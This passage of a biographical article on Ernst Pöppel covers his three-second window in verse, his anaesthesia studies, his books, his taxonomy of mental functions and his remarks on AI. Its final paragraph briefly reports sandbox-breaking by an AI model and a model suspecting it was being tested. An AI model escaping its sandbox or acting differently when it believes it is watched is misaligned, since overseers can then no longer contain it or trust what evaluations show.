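The three-second window reached a wider audience through poetry. In August 1983 the magazine *Poetry* published "The Neural Lyre", an essay by the American poet Frederick Turner and Pöppel. They had measured spoken verse in many languages and found that a line typically lasted about three seconds, the length Pöppel had given for the subjective present. An English pentameter, the ten-syllable line of Shakespeare's sonnets, averaged 3.3 seconds. The essay also attacked free verse, which it described as well suited to the needs of bureaucratic and even totalitarian states.

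In *There is no psychological limit on the duration of metrical lines* (2013), Fabb objected that Turner and Pöppel had not recorded which poems they measured or who read them. He and a colleague timed 1,155 lines from 54 publicly available recordings and found that 59 percent lasted longer than three seconds and 26 percent longer than four. In Jonathan Keeble's reading of Shakespeare's sonnet 127, 13 of the 14 lines exceeded three seconds. In *Poetic Line Length* (Literary Universals, 2017), Fabb suggested that a line may have to fit into working memory, which would limit the number of words but not the duration.

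Yu and Bao (2020), in *The three second time window in poems and language processing in general*, replied that Fabb had mistaken an average for a ceiling. They calculated that the poems in his own collection had an average line of 3.4 seconds, close to the predicted value. This is a fair point about what Pöppel claimed, but it weakens the explanation, because if a line has to fit inside a window of about three seconds, an average of three seconds means many lines are too long. The averages of individual poems in Fabb's collection also range from 1.3 to 5.3 seconds.

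Yu and Bao then considered whether lines last three seconds because they contain similar numbers of syllables. Across 15 kinds of verse from the 1983 data, they found no significant link between the number of syllables and the duration, though 15 cases are too few to rule one out. One of the 15, a Latin couplet, has 33 syllables in 3.5 seconds, more than twice the pace they report for students' ordinary speech, but leaving it out did not change their result. Their better evidence is a 2018 experiment by Bao and others, in which German listeners who knew no Chinese preferred Chinese verse lines of around three seconds. This suggests that listeners prefer lines of that length, but does not explain why.

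Pöppel's CV lists a "Levinson Award of the American Poetry Association" for 1984. According to the ULP profile, he and Turner received it together for their work on verse. Academia Europaea, which elected Pöppel in 2015, gives the same name and date in its entry *Ernst Pöppel*. All three profiles probably rely on information from Pöppel himself, and they probably name the wrong awarding body, since the Levinson Prize is one of the annual prizes of *Poetry*, the magazine that published the essay. Pöppel's share in the prize is also uncertain, because the contents list in Poetry's *August 1983* (1983) names only Turner as the essay's author.

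### Later support from Munich and Peking

The newest experiments supporting the window come from researchers close to Pöppel. In *The temporal transition zone*, Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024) revisited an old result that Pöppel had obtained from a single person. Students heard a two-second tone, waited, and then reproduced its length. They produced 1.94 seconds on average after a one-second pause and 2.09 seconds after a two-second pause. With pauses of four seconds or more, their answers settled at a slightly longer value. When every pause lasted at least five seconds, the rise disappeared.

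Zhao and colleagues attribute this rise to the three-second window. The rise seems real, but a curve that climbs and gradually flattens can be explained without a window that ends at three seconds. The paper also contains reporting errors. It gives 12 participants for the first experiment, but its statistics imply 18, and four averages in the fourth experiment are identical to averages in the second, which had different participants.

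### Listening to the brain under anaesthesia

The shorter window had a practical use in anaesthesia. A patient under general anaesthesia cannot tell the doctors if awareness returns, so Pöppel and Christian Madler looked for a sign of it in the brain's electrical response to sounds. In a person who is awake, part of this response oscillates at about 40 hertz. In 1987 they reported that this oscillation disappears under general anaesthesia and proposed using it to monitor awareness.

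Further studies followed until 1997, including some on heart operations, Caesarean sections and several drugs. In 1991 Madler, Pöppel and colleagues found that the anaesthetic isoflurane suppressed the ripple but not the earlier response from the brainstem. They concluded that the ripple arises higher up, probably in the circuits between the thalamus and the cortex. A 1994 paper with Dierk Schwender and others examined patients whose ripple had not completely disappeared. According to Pöppel's summary, these patients could store information during the operation without being able to recall it consciously later. This would give anaesthetists a reason to watch for any remaining ripple.

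Pöppel thought the results also supported his theory. Some patients said that no time at all had passed between going under and waking up, which people do not usually say after sleep. If the oscillation creates the events that make up conscious experience, stopping it should also remove the sense of time. But an anaesthetic changes a great deal in the brain at once, so the ripple could be a reliable sign of awareness without producing it. Pöppel's statement in *Lost in time* that these patients "process no sensory information at all" is also too strong, because the brainstem still responded to sound.

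### Jülich

In 1991, according to his CV, Pöppel received an offer to chair the national research centre at Jülich in western Germany, which had begun as a nuclear research facility. From 1992 to 1997 he sat on its board of directors, on leave from LMU. It is unclear from the CV why the offer of the chairmanship became a seat on the board. He was responsible for the life sciences (brain research and biotechnology), environmental research and mathematical modelling.

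The ULP profile calls this "a semi-political position", and the Academia Europaea entry gives the same dates. Neither mentions a programme he started or closed, a budget he controlled or a dispute he settled, so his influence at Jülich is much harder to judge than his research. That research continued, and the tapping experiment, several of the anaesthesia studies and a 1997 summary of his theory of time all appeared during these five years.

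### Bad Tölz and Peking

Back in Munich, Pöppel founded the Human Science Center at LMU in 1997 with the neuroscientist Gerhard Neuweiler, to bring together researchers from different faculties. According to the ULP profile, its members are about 100 scientists from various countries. From 2000 Pöppel also directed the Generation Research Program in Bad Tölz, a town south of Munich, which studied mental abilities in old age and technology that older people can use comfortably. He held the post until 2014, according to his Academia Europaea entry.

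In 2002 he became a guest professor of psychology at Peking University. Yan Bao, who works there and at his Munich institute, has been one of his most frequent co-authors since then, and co-wrote the reply to Fabb and the paper on the 2024 experiments. Both papers appeared in the Chinese *PsyCh Journal*. Pöppel later became its editor-in-chief, according to the ULP profile, which gives no date.

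## Books, honours and views on artificial intelligence

Pöppel wrote or edited about 25 books, according to his CV from the Institute of Medical Psychology. ULP puts the number written for the general public at "some 10". In his annotated list, Pöppel describes the four main ones in a sentence or two each.

### Four books on the mind

*Lust und Schmerz* ("Pleasure and Pain", 1982) takes up the idea, which Pöppel traces to antiquity, that every experience comes with an emotional evaluation, above all as pleasant or painful. On this view, disliking sour milk is part of tasting it, rather than a judgement made afterwards.

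*Grenzen des Bewußtseins* ("Limits of Consciousness", 1985) deals with the limits of what people can perceive and think, which Pöppel attributes to their evolutionary heritage. It had a second edition and was translated into seven other languages. The reference entry *Poeppel, Ernst* lists the English version as *Mindworks: Time and Conscious Experience* (1988), and its subtitle suggests that the book draws heavily on his work on time.

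In *Der Rahmen* ("The Frame", 2006), Pöppel set out his basic convictions and tried to write the book the way he does science, by making use of lucky finds. Its main idea is complementarity as a "generative principle", meaning that mental life arises only when two opposed processes work together. To see an object, for example, the brain needs both signals from the eyes and its own expectations. *Complementarity As Generative Principle* (Bao, von Stosch and colleagues, 2017), which Pöppel co-wrote, finds the same idea in Heraclitus, Laozi and Kant, and applies it to genes and culture and to discrete and continuous time. It also applies the idea to memory, because people picture themselves in remembered scenes although they could not have seen themselves at the time.

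That range is also a weakness, because it is hard to think of a result that would count against a principle that fits so many pairs. Bao and colleagues themselves want scientific models to be simple, exact, similar to what they represent and able to yield predictions.

*Zum Entscheiden geboren* ("Born to Decide", 2008) explains in ten chapters what managers might learn from brain research about making decisions. A year earlier, Pöppel had co-written a brain-imaging study in which intuitive decisions involved areas linked to emotion and personal identity more strongly than explicit ones did. He thought this might explain why people trust intuitive decisions more, though it doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

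### Stupidity and intuition

Pöppel wrote three later books with Beatrice Wagner, a couples and sex therapist who also teaches at LMU. The first was *Je älter, desto besser* ("The Older, the Better", 2011). DW, Germany's international broadcaster, summed up his view of ageing as that a healthy brain keeps getting better. However, the evidence it reported was that vocabulary, verbal memory and spatial reasoning peak between the ages of 40 and 56, which is later than many people would expect but still implies a decline afterwards.

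In *Dummheit* ("Stupidity", first published in 2013), Pöppel and Wagner (2015) call human beings a *Fehlkonstruktion*, a faulty design. Most chapters name something that makes people stupid, such as speed, too much knowledge, too many friends, listening to experts and even reading. Their examples include share trading in nanoseconds and large building projects that failed. They write in the preface that people are not computers that anyone can upgrade at will. People have physiological limits, and pushing one of these too far causes problems elsewhere.

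They also maintain that individuals know no more than people did a thousand years ago, and that knowledge has only been redistributed. A society can build an airliner for nearly a thousand passengers, but none of its members could build one alone, and hardly anyone could still survive under Stone Age conditions. The point about the division of labour is sound, but the claim that individuals know no more than before is a guess, since nobody can add up a medieval farmer's knowledge of weather and animals and compare it with what an accountant knows today.

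In the third book, *Traut Euch zu denken!* ("Dare to Think!", first published in 2016), Pöppel and Wagner (2018) offer a remedy. They defend intuition, prejudice, forgetting and boredom as useful parts of thinking. They argue that thinking has no value in itself and only serves action, so it does not matter how someone arrives at the right thing to do. They don't want to abolish logic. Asked whether a doctor should feel with a patient or analyse the case from outside, they answer that a good doctor does both, one after the other.

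Pöppel and Wagner's examples of intuition are weaker than their general point. The chemist August Kekulé saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, as a snake biting its own tail, but people retell the dreams that turned out to be right and don't record the others. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a missile warning as a false alarm, may not have needed intuition, because he could have reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would hardly fire a single missile. Pöppel and Wagner also write that people have no sense for statistics, which is a reason to distrust hunches whenever probabilities matter.

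### Honours and work after 2008

Pöppel received the J. E. Purkinje Medal of the Czech Medical Societies in 1988. In 1993 he became a member of the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences. His CV, Academia Europaea and KrimDok's *Pöppel, Ernst 1940-*, a Tübingen library record that includes his membership number, all give that year, but one biographical summary gives 1992. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts in Salzburg admitted him in 1997 and made him its dean of science in 2004. In 2005 he received the Bavarian Constitutional Medal in silver, for public service according to the ULP profile.

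Two more academies elected him after he retired, Academia Europaea in 2015 and the Russian Academy of Education in 2016. The 2016 date comes from his profile at NIL, a research unit that lists him as professor and director. He also holds an honorary degree from the Russian State University of the Humanities and was a visiting professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences from 2013 to 2014. In its biography of him, Academia Europaea quotes the motto "Scientists are natural ambassadors", which fits these links with Russia and China.

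Pöppel continued to work after retiring in 2008. In 2009 he became director of the Parmenides Center for Art and Science in Pullach, near Munich. In October 2026, when he was 86, the Institute of Medical Psychology still listed him as leader of its cognitive neuroscience group, with six doctoral students. Much of the group's work after 2008 used art to study the brain. Its members scanned the brains of a professional singer and of people looking at surrealist pictures or landscape paintings. Bao and colleagues report from this research that the brain effortlessly distinguishes physically possible scenes from impossible ones.

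Pöppel's group was still productive in 2023, with 14 papers for that year on its own list, Pöppel Lab. Thirteen appeared in *PsyCh Journal*, which Pöppel himself came to edit. He co-wrote two of the 14, including the only one published elsewhere, a study of how people's sense of time adapts to their surroundings.

### What-functions and how-functions

Since the 1980s, Pöppel has been concerned that psychology and neuroscience lack a taxonomy of functions, a classification of what the mind does. This concern leads directly to his remarks on artificial intelligence. He and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that biology and chemistry became accepted sciences only after they had such systems. Psychologists make do with textbook chapter titles, such as perception, memory, attention and emotion, and treat each one as a separate thing because there is a word for it.

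In 1989 Pöppel proposed his own taxonomy, which divides mental functions into two classes. What-functions supply the content of consciousness, such as a percept, a memory, a feeling or an intention. How-functions, which he also calls logistical, keep the brain able to produce that content. They include attention, the timing of processes and the daily rhythm of activation. When someone hears a word, for example, the word is the content, while being awake, listening and joining the sounds into a unit are logistical functions. He considered the two classes together necessary and sufficient for cognition.

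Pöppel's division separates content from logistics. By this division, attention helps to produce perceptions and isn't a further kind of content, so textbooks that treat perception and attention as similar functions make a category mistake. The division can also change a diagnosis. In 1997 Pöppel, Elzbieta Szelag and Nicole von Steinbüchel reported that patients with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly after damage to the left side of the brain, could no longer group successive events in time without effort. Pöppel suggested that this loss might underlie their trouble with language. If so, an apparent defect of content would be one of logistics, and therapy should begin with timing. He and von Steinbüchel had drawn up a scheme in 1993 for choosing a form of rehabilitation on this basis.

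His evidence for the taxonomy comes from patients. In another 1993 paper he argued that damage at the same place in the brain takes away the same abilities in different people, so a catalogue of losses can serve as a catalogue of functions. Only what exists can be lost, according to the 2017 paper. That is true, but it does not establish how many functions were lost. A stroke can destroy several functions that happen to lie side by side, just as the lights and the refrigerator in a house always fail together when the fuse they share blows.

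Other researchers have used the scheme. *Temporal Information Processing and its Relation to Executive Functions in Elderly Individuals* (2016) adopts the same two classes and puts planning among the how-functions, because planning starts, stops and switches other activities. But a plan also has content, and a person can be as aware of a plan as of a memory. With only two classes and a disputed border between them, the scheme is still far less developed than the periodic table. Bao and colleagues concede that the taxonomy exists only "in a rudimentary form". Pöppel nevertheless continued to work on it, publishing a polemic with Eva Ruhnau in 2011 and another joint paper in 2022.

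### A robot's complaint about people

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Pöppel (2015) answered in *An Extraterrestrial Observation About Human Hubris*, written in the voice of a human-looking robot from another world that has come to observe people. The robot finds it funny that people want to build artificial intelligence to match their own when they cannot say what their own intelligence is. It argues that anyone who wants to simulate something should first find out what it is, and that this is impossible at present because there is no taxonomy of functions.

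It then goes through four frames of reference that researchers use instead of a single one. Some researchers measure the mind against the physical world and ask how a brightness or a length appears to an observer, which covers only part of mental life. Others rely on language and assume that a word such as "intelligence" stands for something real, although such words are recent and mean different things in different languages. A third group studies patients and treats the loss of a function as proof that the function exists, but the robot doubts whether everything in the mind can be lost separately. The rest use common sense without a theory. The robot concludes that engineers have nothing to copy, because none of the four frames yields a precise concept of intelligence.

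Pöppel explains the muddle using four sources of error that the English philosopher Francis Bacon described in his *Novum Organum* of 1620. According to Bacon, people go wrong because of human nature, personal experience, the language they use and theories they hold without noticing. Under human nature, Pöppel adds limits inherited from evolution, such as reacting too fast and having no sense for statistics. Under language, he adds that much knowledge is tacit, so anyone who looks for intelligence only in what people can put into words will miss part of it.

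The robot could help but refuses, because people reject whatever they did not invent themselves. The refusal and the superior intelligence of robots are jokes, but the low opinion of people is only half a joke, since Pöppel had published a book on human stupidity two years before. The complaint about the missing taxonomy is serious. The 2017 paper repeats it in plain academic prose and calls the lack of a taxonomy the greatest problem of psychology and brain science.

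The robot and Pöppel disagree, however, about the frame based on patients. Bao and colleagues say they favour it, and Pöppel built his own taxonomy on it. He may have been making fun of himself, or he may have thought the doubt was fair but the approach still the best available. The robot also mocks scientists who let "colorful pictures by machines" replace thinking, and the 2017 paper gives a reason for this criticism. Functional brain scans show that an area takes part in a task, but not whether its cells are exciting or inhibiting others. Pöppel's group went on publishing such scans, which he and his co-authors defended as a pragmatic choice. The same objection applies to the 2007 study of intuition.

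### Theorems without a taxonomy

Pöppel has few recorded views on artificial intelligence, and none of them address its risks or how governments should regulate it. The NIL profile lists the subject among the fields he has connected with psychology, but no title in the Pöppel Lab list for 2022 or 2023 mentions it. In 1991, however, he and six colleagues contributed a paper on modelling cognition mathematically to a conference on knowledge-based computer systems.

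The robot's claim that no taxonomy exists is too strong. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) points to several, including the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy. It also builds on a list of 14 capabilities drawn from human psychology, the study of animals, and AI. Researchers have used this list to work out which abilities a given job or benchmark requires.

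Pöppel's more careful wording of 2017, that there is no *generally accepted* taxonomy of functions, is easier to defend. Models of human abilities mostly start from differences in people's test scores, so they may leave out a function that everyone performs equally well, such as combining the sight and sound of a clap.

But the robot was wrong that engineers need a taxonomy. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Nobody first had to settle what attention or memory is. Developers choose tasks, measure how well a system does on them and adjust it until it does better. Engineers improved the steam engine in much the same way before physicists agreed on what heat was.

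Pöppel could reply that he was talking about simulating the human mind, and that a machine may prove a theorem by different means. That reply is fair and saves part of his argument, since success at tasks does not define intelligence, and even a hard proof does not show which human functions the machine shares. But the remaining claim is much narrower than the essay's claim that the lack of a taxonomy rules out the whole project "as a real scientific and technological endeavor".

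He took a different view in the abstract of a 2023 lecture. He argued that the brain's states cannot be computed because they depend on one another, whereas people program artificial systems to be predictable. But interdependence does not make a system impossible to compute. Winds, temperatures and pressures in the atmosphere also depend on one another, and meteorologists compute them every day. Their forecasts fail after a week or two because small measurement errors grow, which makes the weather hard to predict but not impossible to compute. The brain may be even harder to predict, but Pöppel would need another reason to conclude that it cannot be computed.

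The second half describes a pocket calculator better than a current AI model. Developers write the procedure that trains such a model, and its behaviour results from the training. They often learn what it will do only by testing it, and the tests can be misleading. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that this Anthropic model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than the company's other recent models did. Anthropic said that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.
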